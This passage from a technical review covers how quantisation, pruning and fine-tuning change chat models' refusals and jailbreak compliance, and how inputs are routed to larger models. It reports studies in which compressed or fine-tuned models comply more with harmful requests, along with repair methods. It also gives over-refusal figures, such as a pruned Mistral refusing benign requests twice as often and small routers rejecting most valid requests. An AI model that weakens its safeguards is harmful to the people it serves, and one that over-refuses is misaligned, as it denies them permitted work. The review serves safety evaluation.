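- The shuffled versions apply the same errors to different weights within each group of 64.
- The random versions replace the errors with random numbers of the same overall size.
- The scaled versions apply half or twice the real error, so the weight becomes 0.815 or 0.77.

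The table shows the change in compliance compared with the original, in percentage points.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three random versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
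| Average of those six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The direction of the change depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors. The shuffled and random versions moved in both directions and averaged close to zero, whereas they would have moved the same way as the real copy if each model had a fixed response to any disturbance. Reversing the error also reversed the estimated effect, although neither mirror result is significant by itself.

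The loss formula for compressed image classifiers suggests why. Its first term, g · d, changes sign when the weight changes are reversed and halves when they are halved. About 7 of Llama's 10.3 points behave this way. The other 3.3 stay negative when the weight changes are reversed, just as the formula's curvature term keeps its sign.

The experiment doesn't show that real rounding affects refusals more than random noise does. Llama's six shuffled and random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the real copy is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average. It's more reasonable to assume that the effect varies widely from one 4-bit file to another, and that a developer can learn a particular file's effect only by testing it.

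Other compressed versions of the same models support this. AWQ, a 4-bit method that uses sample text to protect the most important weights, raised Qwen2.5's forced-start compliance by 4.8 points but had no clear effect on Llama. Q4_K_M, a popular format, had no significant effect on either model. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, worsened prediction of ordinary text the most, but barely changed Qwen2.5's forced-start result and lowered Llama's compliance with jailbreaks by 16 points.

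Measures of text quality can miss these changes. With half the rounding error, Llama predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

### Good quality scores with far fewer refusals

Kadadekar (2026, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*) tested whether good quality scores can stand in for a safety test, using 45 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Kadadekar called a version a hidden danger if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points, or rose, while its refusals fell by at least 10 points.

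Nine versions met this definition, including seven of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ. The quality score is BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer.

| Version | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
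| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Compression is unlikely to have made the smallest Llama much better, so the 8-point rises are also a reason to doubt the quality score. The 68-point fall seems to have been measured by searching replies for typical refusal phrases, because the largest change the AI judge found in any GPTQ version was 51 points. Either figure would be a serious failure, and a developer who checked only quality would have released the model.

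Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign that would take less work to check. Four measurements of the models' internal workings did not identify the dangerous versions. A score based on how the wording of refusals had changed flagged all nine dangerous versions, plus a borderline tenth, and rated 23 others low-risk. But Kadadekar chose the score's ingredients and cut-off using the same models, so it may work less well on new ones. It also saves little effort, since the developer still has to run the harmful requests to see how the model words its refusals.

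### Incoherent replies can look like safety

A compressed model can also fail to help with a harmful request because it no longer writes sensible text. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted such replies separately. It tested LLaVA, a 13-billion-weight model that answers questions about images, on 420 inputs with harmful content in the text or the picture.

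| Version | Genuine refusals | Incoherent replies | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

The half-pruned model's genuine refusals fell by almost half, and 72% of its coherent replies complied. It would still rank as the safest of the four models on a test that counted only harmful answers. The 4-bit version still wrote coherent text and complied slightly more often than the original. Its refusals fell by five points, or about 21 replies, and some of that drop could be chance.

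Pruning can also make a model refuse more if developers choose which weights to remove for that purpose. Si and colleagues collected safe and unsafe answers from a model and used a version of Wanda to score how active each weight was during each kind. They divided each weight's unsafe score by its safe score. A weight that scores 0.6 on unsafe answers and 0.1 on safe ones has a ratio of 6, so it is removed before a weight that scores 0.9 on both, which has a ratio of 1. The team removed weights in stages until at least 3% were gone, testing several orders of removal.

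Unsafe answers from the 7-billion-weight Mistral fell from 22.8% to 1.17%, but over-refusal doubled from 22.7% to 46.0%. A general quality score also fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10, a larger drop than the "minimal utility loss" described in the abstract. The trade-off was better in a Mistral model with 12 billion weights, where unsafe answers fell from 24.2% to 4.33% and over-refusal rose from 17.7% to 25.3%, though quality again fell by about a point.

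### Why audits disagree

Kadadekar found that AWQ cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusals by 22.7 points. Kaya applied AWQ to a model of the same name and found no significant change. Kadadekar found that GPTQ cut refusals by 20.9 points, while Kaya found that it cut compliance with jailbreaks by 5.2 points. The two studies compressed the model separately and tested it with different prompts and judges, so their results may not contradict each other.

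Some of the disagreement comes from the files, because two programs can round the same weights differently under the same method name. Two of Kaya's models also changed in opposite directions under the same method, so an audit of one model is weak evidence about another.

The prompts matter just as much. When Kaya gave Llama the same 400 jailbreaks but supplied a short, agreeable opening to each reply, the 10.3-point difference disappeared. The rounding had apparently affected only how Llama began its replies.

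The choice of judge can also change the result greatly. In Kaya's forced-start test, the AI judge labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5's replies harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. In Kadadekar's study, phrase matching and the AI judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart for one Mistral version.

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found that a search for refusal phrases such as "I can't" had missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe. The error made one Llama model's rate of harmful answers look several times higher than it was, as if the model's safety training had collapsed.

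### Quantisation that includes extra training

Some compression methods also train the model on example conversations, which can affect refusals more than the rounding does. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model that originally complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. The table shows how often it complied after compression with harmless example conversations.

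| Method | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% |

The paper presents these results mainly as a cost of quantisation, but the 8-bit versions did almost as badly as the 4-bit ones. Rounding to 8 bits should do far less damage than rounding to 4, so the extra training is a more likely main cause. When the training data contained only ten harmful examples instead of harmless ones, compliance in the 4-bit versions rose to between 71% and 85%.

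The team also tested AWQ, which involves no such training. At 4 bits, it raised compliance by about 17 points, from 25.1% for the uncompressed model to 42.4% on the same test and settings. These figures aren't comparable with the original model's 0.3%, because they come from a harder test that varies how the model chooses its words.

The paper's repair method, also called Q-resafe, uses the original model as a guide:

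1. Give the same prompts to the original and the quantised model. Mark the original's answer as preferred and the quantised model's as rejected.
2. Score each weight by its size times its gradient, as in SNIP pruning, to estimate which weights matter most for safety.
3. Train only the highest-scoring weights to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and repeat the scoring from time to time.
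4. Round the changes so that the repaired model stays in the low-bit format.

The third step uses a method called direct preference optimisation, with this loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(new ÷ old probability of preferred answer) − ln(new ÷ old probability of rejected answer)])

"Old" is the quantised model before repair, and "new" is the same model during repair. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

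Repair cut the 4-bit QLoRA model's harmful compliance from 42.3% to 2.4%. Training every weight in the same way worked equally well but took 3.8 GPU hours instead of 1.2, so selecting weights saved time but made the model no safer than training all of them. Chen and colleagues measured quality with two general tests, which would not show whether the repaired model had started refusing harmless requests.

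### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect on an uncompressed model. In an early demonstration, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo on common sets of harmless instructions, then tested them on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated how harmful each answer was. Both models became less safe, though the damage was smaller than when the team deliberately trained them on harmful examples.

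The formula for fine-tuning shows how this can happen:

loss = −Σ ln(probability that the model gives the example answer)

The fine-tuning loss is computed only on the examples in the training set. If none of them is a harmful request, nothing in the loss preserves refusals, and a model that has stopped refusing can have the same loss as one that still refuses.

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its earlier safety training as its weights change, or the new examples may teach it to put helpfulness first. For example, if a shop fine-tunes a customer-service model on 10,000 past conversations, and every answer does what the customer asked, the new training data contains no refusals.

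Later research reviewed by Paramkusham found that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has learned to begin every reply with an answer may therefore stop refusing after quite a small change. Another study in that review found that the weight changes affecting safety overlap with those affecting general ability, so developers can't simply freeze a separate "safety part" of the model.

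*RefusalGuard* (2026) found the same problem in a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Harmless fine-tuning on medical questions weakened the model's refusals. After fine-tuning on general instructions, it refused only 60.5% to 65.5% of the requests in three sets of harmful prompts. The paper proposes a fine-tuning method that protects the internal patterns associated with refusing, and reports that it preserves refusals better but slightly lowers scores on the new task.

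Medical specialisation can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The effect on MedGemma depended on model size.

*TRIDENT* (2025) tested models on harmful requests in finance, medicine and law, and several specialised law and finance models were among the least safe. One medical model had trouble with subtly harmful requests, such as whether a doctor may withhold a test result from a patient. A general set of harmful requests would probably miss that weakness, so a specialised model also needs test requests written by people who know the field. However, these comparisons are between different models, and some of the specialised ones may have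 had little safety training before they were specialised.

### Does mixing in safety examples help?

An obvious remedy is to include safety examples in the fine-tuning data. Paramkusham tested this on three models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion weights, each fine-tuned for healthcare, law and finance. The study used 200 harmful requests and repeated each training run three times.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised harmful compliance by an average of 3.3 points in the models that already had safety training. The largest rise was 10.3 points, in a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned for healthcare. Mixing in safety examples made things worse, raising compliance by 9.6 points on average and by up to 45 in individual cases. Direct preference optimisation after the fine-tuning had little effect, as did adding the weight changes from a separate round of safety training.

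This was not a fair test of the idea, because many of the safety examples may have taught the model to comply. The examples came from a collection of conversations in which people had chosen the better of two answers, and the better answer isn't necessarily a refusal.

The runs with safety examples also involved much more training. For law, they used 64,949 legal examples instead of 15,000 and updated the weights after every 16 examples instead of every 32. Including the added safety examples, they had about nine times as many updates for law and about three times as many for healthcare. The extra training alone could have weakened refusals.

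By contrast, retraining restored the depth-pruned models' refusals only when the examples included refusals. Developers who try this should use harmful requests paired with clear refusals, ideally written by the original model. They should also add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything on a sensitive topic. To find out whether the examples help, they need to compare training runs of the same length with and without them.

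Fine-tuning can change more than a model's refusals, so other behaviour needs checking too. In Paramkusham's tests, the Gemma model lost 5.6 to 6.9 points on a test of common misconceptions after fine-tuning for healthcare and finance, while a Llama model gained about 2 points after fine-tuning for law and finance.

### A check before release

A developer who has compressed or fine-tuned a chat model can test its refusals in five steps:

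1. Collect harmful requests, including disguised ones and some specific to the product. Collect harmless requests too, including some that look harmful. Keep part of each set unused until the final test.
2. Run the original model and the exact file for release on the same prompts, with the instructions and sampling settings that users will get.
3. Make a version with a change that should be harmless, and run it on the same prompts. For a quantised model, this can be an 8-bit copy. For a fine-tuned one, a second training run with a different random seed shows how much results vary by chance.
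4. Have people label every pair of replies to which the automatic judge gave different labels, plus a random sample of the other pairs. They shouldn't know which model wrote which reply.
5. Report the rates of harmful compliance, over-refusal and incoherent replies separately, each with its change from the original and a 95% interval.

The number of prompts depends on how many labels change. When the overall rate moves only a little, the 95% interval for the change extends about this far either side of the estimate:

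1.96 × √(churn ÷ number of prompts)

With a churn of 18%, as in two of Kaya's 4-bit models, the margin is 4.2 points for 400 prompts and 3 points for 770. With 770 prompts, people would have to read about 140 pairs with different labels. The random sample of the other pairs should be larger than Kaya's 25 per group, because a few unexpected cases can dominate the result in a small sample.

If a model fails at 4 bits, the developer can try 8 bits or another 4-bit format, then repeat the test on the new file. A model that passes after fine-tuning needs another test after quantisation. As with rare classes, the developer should set separate limits beforehand for the rise in harmful compliance and the rise in over-refusal, and apply them to the unfavourable end of each interval.

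## Passing inputs to a larger model

A compact model that does badly on a high-cost class may still be usable if the system passes the inputs the compact model is likely to get wrong to a larger model or a person, which engineers call escalation. In the video cascade that Shen and colleagues built, the compact network escalated every input it labelled "other", but a better rule would also depend on how serious a mistake would be.

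### When a call is worth its price

Suppose the compact model has a probability p_small of getting an input wrong and the larger model has a probability p_large. An error costs L, and a call to the larger model costs c, including any harm from the delay. The expected costs are:

- keep the compact model's answer: L × p_small
- escalate: c + L × p_large

Escalating is therefore worthwhile when:

L × (p_small − p_large) > c

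If a call to the larger model costs 0.01 and an error costs 1, the call is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an error by more than one percentage point. If an error costs 1,000, the reduction only has to exceed 0.001 percentage points.

The system needs different confidence thresholds for ordinary and high-cost inputs. Suppose the larger model always halves the probability of an error. The system should then escalate an ordinary input when the compact model's confidence is below 98%, and a high-cost one when it is below 99.998%. If the system used 98% for both, it would not escalate a high-cost input with a confidence of 99%, although doing so would save an average of 500 times the price of the call. If it used 99.998% for both, it would escalate almost every ordinary input, and most of those calls would cost more than they saved.

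Developers also could not check the higher threshold, because by the rule of three, showing that an error rate is below 0.002% takes about 150,000 examples without a mistake. For a high-cost class, the average benefit of escalating is easier to measure. Suppose a developer runs both models on 400 examples of the class. Only the larger model is right on 60 of them, and only the compact model is right on 10. The larger model therefore lowers the error rate by 50 ÷ 400, or 12.5 percentage points. If an error costs 1,000, each call to the larger model saves 125 on average, so the system should escalate every input that it can recognise as belonging to the class.

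*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, also argues that routing should depend on the severity of a mistake as well as its probability. Its cost formula adds the price of retries and human review. It leaves out harms that have no defensible price, such as a severe clinical error, and the paper sets a maximum probability for each of these instead. A system has to meet those limits in every affected group before anyone compares costs.

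### How to recognise inputs worth escalating

The signal that needs the least computation is the top-class probability, which the compact model has already calculated. If the model gives 70% to coyote and 25% to wolf, the top-class probability is 70%. Some systems use the margin between the top two classes, here 45 points. Both measure how sure the compact model is, not how much a larger model would help. Both can also be high when the compact model is wrong, for example when it assigns a rare input to a frequent class or has lost a fact in compression.

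Another signal is whether the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Semantic entropy measures this in four steps:

1. Ask the compact model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers, q, and calculate −Σ q × log₂ q.
4. Escalate if the result is above a threshold.

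In an example from *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026), a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights answered a four-option question five times, giving D, A, B, D and C. The entropy of these answers is 1.92 bits, whereas five identical answers would give 0. Because the entropy was above the threshold of 1.34, the system passed the question to a model with 3 billion weights, which correctly answered B. The threshold is fairly lenient, since three Ds and two As would have given an entropy of 0.97 and the system would have accepted D.

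Running a model several times on the same input doesn't reveal a mistake it makes consistently. A model that gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten has a 59% chance of giving it five times in a row.

A trained router predicts from the input alone whether the compact model will do well enough. To train one, developers run both models on a sample of inputs, score the answers and label each input with the model that should handle it. *ECVL-ROUTER* (Tang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a router for questions about images that takes 0.016 seconds, while the compact model takes 0.94 seconds on average and the larger one 7.4. The paper recommends training on data from the intended use, because the router transfers only modestly to other kinds of question.

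These signals are all meant to predict whether the compact model will do well. A separate detector for high-cost topics, such as suicide or drug doses, flags inputs by subject instead, so it can escalate an input even when the compact model is confident. It should escalate even when the chance that an input is high-cost is small. Suppose an error on a high-cost input costs 1,000 and escalating the input lowers the probability of an error by 5 percentage points. Escalating it then saves 50 on average. If a call to the larger model costs 0.01, the call is worth making when the chance that the input is high-cost exceeds one in 5,000.

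### Semantic entropy in seven pairs of models

Mudgal tested several signals on seven pairs of language models, using five tests of reading, common sense and school science. Token probabilities did not help. In 32 of the 35 combinations of model pair and test, average token entropy was close to zero whether the answer was right or wrong, because the models gave short answers with almost complete certainty.

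Semantic entropy did better. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five tests.

| Compact model | Larger model | Compact model alone | With escalation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 40.0% | 66.0% | +26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 30.4% | 51.2% | +20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 25.0% | 43.0% | +18.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 31.0% | +8.0 |
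| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.0% | 39.0% | +5.0 |
| SmolLM2 360M | SmolLM2 1.7B | 38.0% | 41.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | 53.0% | 50.0% | −3.0 |

The gain depended heavily on the larger model. SmolLM2 gained 26 points when backed by Phi-3.5-mini but only 3 when backed by its own larger version. Gemma repeated its wrong answers so consistently that its entropy stayed near zero, which gave the system no signal to pass them to the larger model.

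The smaller changes could easily be due to chance, because each test had only 20 to 50 questions. SmolLM2 alone scored 70% on one test in the runs for the first row and 40% on the same test in the runs for the sixth. Some scores were also far below what guessing would produce, including Llama's 0% on a test with two options. The scoring program probably couldn't read many of those answers, so part of the gain elsewhere may come from larger models following the answer format better.

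The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the signal. None of the seven methods Mudgal compared sends questions to the larger model at random or sends all of them. With SmolLM2 and Phi-3.5-mini, 80% of the questions in one test went to the larger model, so sending 80% at random would have produced much of the same gain.

Semantic entropy also takes a lot of compute. It used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer. If compute is proportional to the number of weights, five answers from the compact model take more compute than one from the larger model in four of the seven pairs. In those four pairs, asking the larger model every time would take less compute.

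### Which tasks and languages confidence routing helps

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, compared confidence-based escalation with random escalation. They paired compact models of 1 to 1.7 billion weights with larger ones of 3 to 4 billion from the same three families, and tested them on multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The system escalated the half of the questions with the smallest margins. The table shows the range across the three families.

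| Task | Compact model's accuracy | Larger model's accuracy | Gain over random escalation, in points | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37–49% | 63–74% | +1.4 to +4.7 | 21–28% |
| Topic classification | 54–75% | 83–86% | +2.5 to +5.6 | 11–12% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 15–21% | 24–29% | −1.0 to +1.1 | 64–67% |

The compact models' confidence helped in deciding which inputs to pass to a larger model on reading and topic tasks, but hardly at all on knowledge and reasoning tasks. Even on the fifth of reasoning questions where they were most confident, the compact models got 63% to 86% wrong.

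Escalation can also introduce errors. On the reasoning questions, the larger models corrected 15 to 18 of every 100 answers, but their accuracy was only 9 to 10 points higher, so they must also have replaced 7 to 9 right answers with wrong ones. The escalation rule's drop in error probability is therefore negative for some inputs.

Hossen and colleagues found a useful signal in the probabilities from models not much bigger than Mudgal's. They compared only the probabilities of the answer letters and ranked the questions by the result. A ranking can work even when every probability is close to 100%, whereas Mudgal averaged probabilities over whole answers and checked the average against a fixed threshold. Developers should probably try ranking inputs this way before generating repeated answers, which takes more computation.

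The time saved depended on how many inputs the system escalated. Escalating a quarter of them cut running time by 28% to 58% compared with using only the larger model, but escalating half cut it by only 1% to 32%. Low-confidence inputs can be unusually long, so the larger model takes longer to process them. Tang and colleagues' router sent only 18% of its inputs to the larger model, but inputs took 4.5 seconds on average. If the other inputs took the compact model's usual time, the escalated ones averaged about 21 seconds, almost three times the larger model's overall average. The escalation rule should therefore use the larger model's average time on escalated inputs, not on all inputs.

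A single ranking can also send questions in different languages to the larger model at very different rates. When half of all questions were escalated, the gap between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points across the nine combinations of task and model family. English most often had the lowest rate and also had the lowest average, at 44%. Bangla had the highest average, at 53%.

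Equal quotas remove this gap by escalating the least confident half of the inputs in each language. They raised average accuracy in English from 61.1% to 62.5% and lowered it in the other three languages by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy in the worst language rose in one of the nine combinations and fell in five, because the quotas moved calls towards English, where accuracy was already highest. To prevent harm, it is better to give more calls to the groups in which each call prevents the most harm. These results come from multiple-choice tests in four widely spoken languages, so they may not apply to open conversation or to languages with much less training data.

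### Groups on which a model is confidently wrong

Confidence can be worse than random for a group on which the compact model makes confident mistakes. Suppose a compact model labels 60 of 100 inputs from a rare group correctly. It is confident about 20 of these and about 30 of its 40 mistakes. The system keeps those 50 answers and escalates the other 50 to a larger model that is right 80% of the time:

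- by confidence: 20 right from the compact model + 40 from the larger one = 60%
- at random: 30 right from the compact model + 40 from the larger one = 70%

The system has paid for 50 calls and gained nothing, because it kept most of the mistakes.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. They studied models that decline to answer when their confidence is low, which leaves the same answers that a cascade would keep. On all five of their datasets, declining more often raised average accuracy on the remaining answers. But for the group with the lowest accuracy in each dataset, the results were much worse:

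- In photographs of celebrities, its accuracy fell as the model declined more often.
- In bird photographs, chest X-rays and online comments, its accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of the questions. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lung. Like the collapsed-lung detector described earlier, a network trained for this can rely on chest tubes and miss untreated patients. A cascade based on confidence could leave those mistakes with the small model and pass easier cases to the larger one.

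Jones and colleagues had more success with models trained to have similar accuracy in every group. Letting these models decline to answer improved accuracy in all groups. The training requires group labels, which developers often don't have, but the result suggests that developers should fix large accuracy differences between groups in the compact model before adding escalation. For each group, they should also measure the accuracy of the answers the system keeps.

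### When the router makes the mistake

A language model can act as the router, but a very small one may not be accurate enough. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, asked 22 models to label requests as law, finance, healthcare or "reject", which covered harmful requests and unsupported topics. Their score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on supported requests and on requests that should be rejected, so a router has to do well on both.

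| Router | Supported requests labelled correctly | Other requests rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 50.3% | 4.5% | 8.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.4% | 31.2% | 42.22 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 79.7% | 48.6% | 60.35 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90.4% | 90.7% | 90.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.1% | 99.97% | 30.67 |
| Granite 4 Tiny 7B | 37.3% | 99.8% | 54.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.7% | 97.4% | 96.01 |

Šléher and colleagues conclude that models below about 2 billion weights can't distinguish requests they should accept from requests they should reject well enough to be useful. The smallest Gemma accepted over 95% of the requests it should have rejected. Factors other than size also matter, since the 2-billion-weight Qwen did far better than some larger models. Llama 3.2 3B and Granite 4 Tiny had the opposite problem and rejected most valid requests.

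Adding examples to the prompt raised Granite's accuracy on supported requests to 94.9%, but it then rejected only 67.2% of unsupported requests. A simple text classifier scored 87.74 and ran at least a hundred times faster than the language models, so it is worth trying first. The team ran each test once. These routers chose between subjects rather than between a small and a large model, so the results are only indirect evidence about escalation.

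A router can also learn the wrong policy from its training labels. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each model's answers from 1 to 10 and set a minimum acceptable score, usually 6. Their rule labels an input "compact model" in either of these cases:

- The compact model's score reaches the minimum or is at least as high as the larger model's.
- The larger model's score is below the minimum.

The second case saves money by not paying the larger model for an answer that would be unacceptable anyway. But it also trains the router to send the hardest inputs to the compact model. This affects many inputs, since the larger model by itself reached the minimum acceptable score on only 54.9% of the test questions. If the compact model's answer scores 1 and the larger model's scores 5, the rule still chooses the compact model, even if its answer is dangerous.

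Raising the minimum score can make this worse. Tang and colleagues found that as the minimum increased, the share of inputs sent to the compact model first fell, then rose because fewer inputs had an acceptable answer from either model. An operator who sets a very high minimum score for medical questions could therefore end up sending more of them to the compact model.

The router works well for its intended purpose. It kept 82% of inputs on the compact model, and 50.6% of the answers reached the minimum, compared with 45.6% for the compact model alone. For high-cost inputs, developers should add a third label for those that neither model can handle, and either send them to a person or decline to answer.

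### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

ChatGPT is a large-scale example of routing by topic. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models aren't necessarily larger, but they use more computation to work through a problem before they answer, so their answers take longer and cost more, as a larger model's would. OpenAI said these models followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

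Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to strong reactions from GPT-4o users by saying that OpenAI had started testing the system (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The router evaluates each message separately and switches models only temporarily, and ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that the model can change during a conversation without the user noticing.

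In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.03% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some messages fall into more than one category, so the total is at most 0.09%, or about one message in 1,100.

Even a good detector will produce many false alarms at that rate, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose it catches 90% of sensitive messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million messages, it would flag about 810 sensitive ones and 9,990 others, so over nine in ten flags would be false. But the system would escalate only about 1.1% of messages. If each call to the reasoning model counts as 0.01 of an ordinary error, the calls would together count as 108 errors. If the reasoning model lowered the probability of a harmful reply by 5 percentage points, it would prevent about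 40 such replies. Routing would then be worthwhile if a harmful reply is more than about 2.7 times as bad as an ordinary error. The other 90 sensitive messages would stay with the default model, so that model needs to handle them safely too.

OpenAI had also retrained its default model. It estimated that 65% to 80% fewer replies fell short of its standards in the three categories. On difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the updated GPT-5 met the standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. These are the company's own measurements, and they don't show how much routing contributed. OpenAI's statements also omit the detector's recall and false alarm rate, which an outsider would need to judge the router.

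Routing one message at a time can miss a risk that becomes clear only over many messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy from May 2026. A separate model writes short notes about serious warning signs, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later conversations. In tests that spread the signs over several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the rates of safe replies before and after, so how many unsafe replies remained is unclear.

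### When the larger model is unavailable, slow or also wrong

If the larger model is unavailable, the system should use the compact model's answer only if the expected cost of error, L × p_small, is lower than the cost of giving no answer. Suppose that giving no answer costs 5 and the compact model has a 2% chance of being wrong. An ordinary input has an expected cost of 0.02 (1 × 0.02), so the system should use the compact model's answer. A high-cost input has an expected cost of 20 (1,000 × 0.02), so the system should pass it to a person, ask the user to wait or decline to answer.

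The same problem can occur less visibly when the larger model is slow. Many systems return whatever answer they have when a time limit expires, and in a cascade that is the compact model's answer. High-cost inputs then go without the larger model's answer when the system is busiest. Abbas and colleagues warn that an overloaded system may also cut off part of the input or skip a checking step. Operators can reserve capacity for high-cost inputs and process them first. They should also record each time-out as a failed escalation so that it doesn't look like a normal answer.

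The larger model is sometimes wrong too. In Hossen and colleagues' topic test, both models were wrong on 11% to 12% of inputs, so even a perfect router couldn't have raised accuracy above 89%. Agreement between the two models is weak evidence that an answer is right, especially if they learned from similar data. If the larger model can't pass the test for a high-cost class by itself, a person has to make the decision.

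People make mistakes too, and Abbas and colleagues note that even experts rely too much on automated suggestions. Reviewers can reduce this risk by recording their own judgement before they see the model's answer. The system must also escalate no more cases than they can read carefully. Before release, developers should measure recall for each high-cost class on the whole system, including the router and any reviewers, and repeat the test with the larger model switched off.

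## Noticing that the inputs have changed

A system that passes every test before release can still get worse afterwards if its inputs change. Operators usually have to notice this without knowing the right answers. The compact model's own labels can help, but they are least useful for detecting changes in the classes it recognises worst.

### Three kinds of change

| Change | Example | Can an operator detect it without labels? |
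|---|---|---|
| Class-mix shift | Wolves become more common, but look the same | Usually, if the model still recognises wolves |
| Familiar classes look different | Snow covers the road, or a hospital buys a new scanner | Often, but not whether accuracy has fallen |
| New class | An unfamiliar species moves into the area | Only if it looks unlike the known classes |

Software can detect that images have changed by comparing new ones with old ones, for example by their brightness or the features a network extracts from them. Whether the change causes mistakes depends on the model. Noise that barely affects a full-size network can do much more harm to a heavily pruned one, so operators should test the compact model on labelled examples of the new conditions.

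New classes are harder to detect because an ordinary classifier gives them one of its existing labels. If a new animal resembles a coyote, the only visible effect may be a few more coyote labels than usual.

A fourth change is not visible in the inputs, because the right label for the same input changes, so nobody can detect it without new labels. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) calls this concept shift. For example, whether a newspaper article counts as local news depends on where the reader lives.

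Checking for each kind of change separately helps, because the remedies differ. *EdgeMA* (Wang, 2023) describes a video system that first checks whether the setting has changed and then whether the class mix has. If only the mix has changed, correcting the model's scores may be enough. Inputs that look different or belong to a new class usually require new training examples.

### Estimating how common a class has become

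The number of inputs that a model labels as a rare class is a biased count of that class, because it leaves out the misses and includes the false alarms. An operator who knows both error rates can correct it. Let s be the class's true share of the inputs, r the model's recall, and a the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other inputs that the model wrongly gives this label. The flag rate f, the share of all inputs that get the label, is then:

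f = s × r + (1 − s) × a

Solving for s gives:

s = (f − a) ÷ (r − a)

Suppose the compact model from the first worked example, with its recall of 60%, has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it flags 3.95% of inputs, the class's share is (3.95 − 1) ÷ (60 − 1), or 5%. At the original share of 1%, it would have flagged 1.59%. The class has become five times as common, but the flag rate is only about two and a half times as high.

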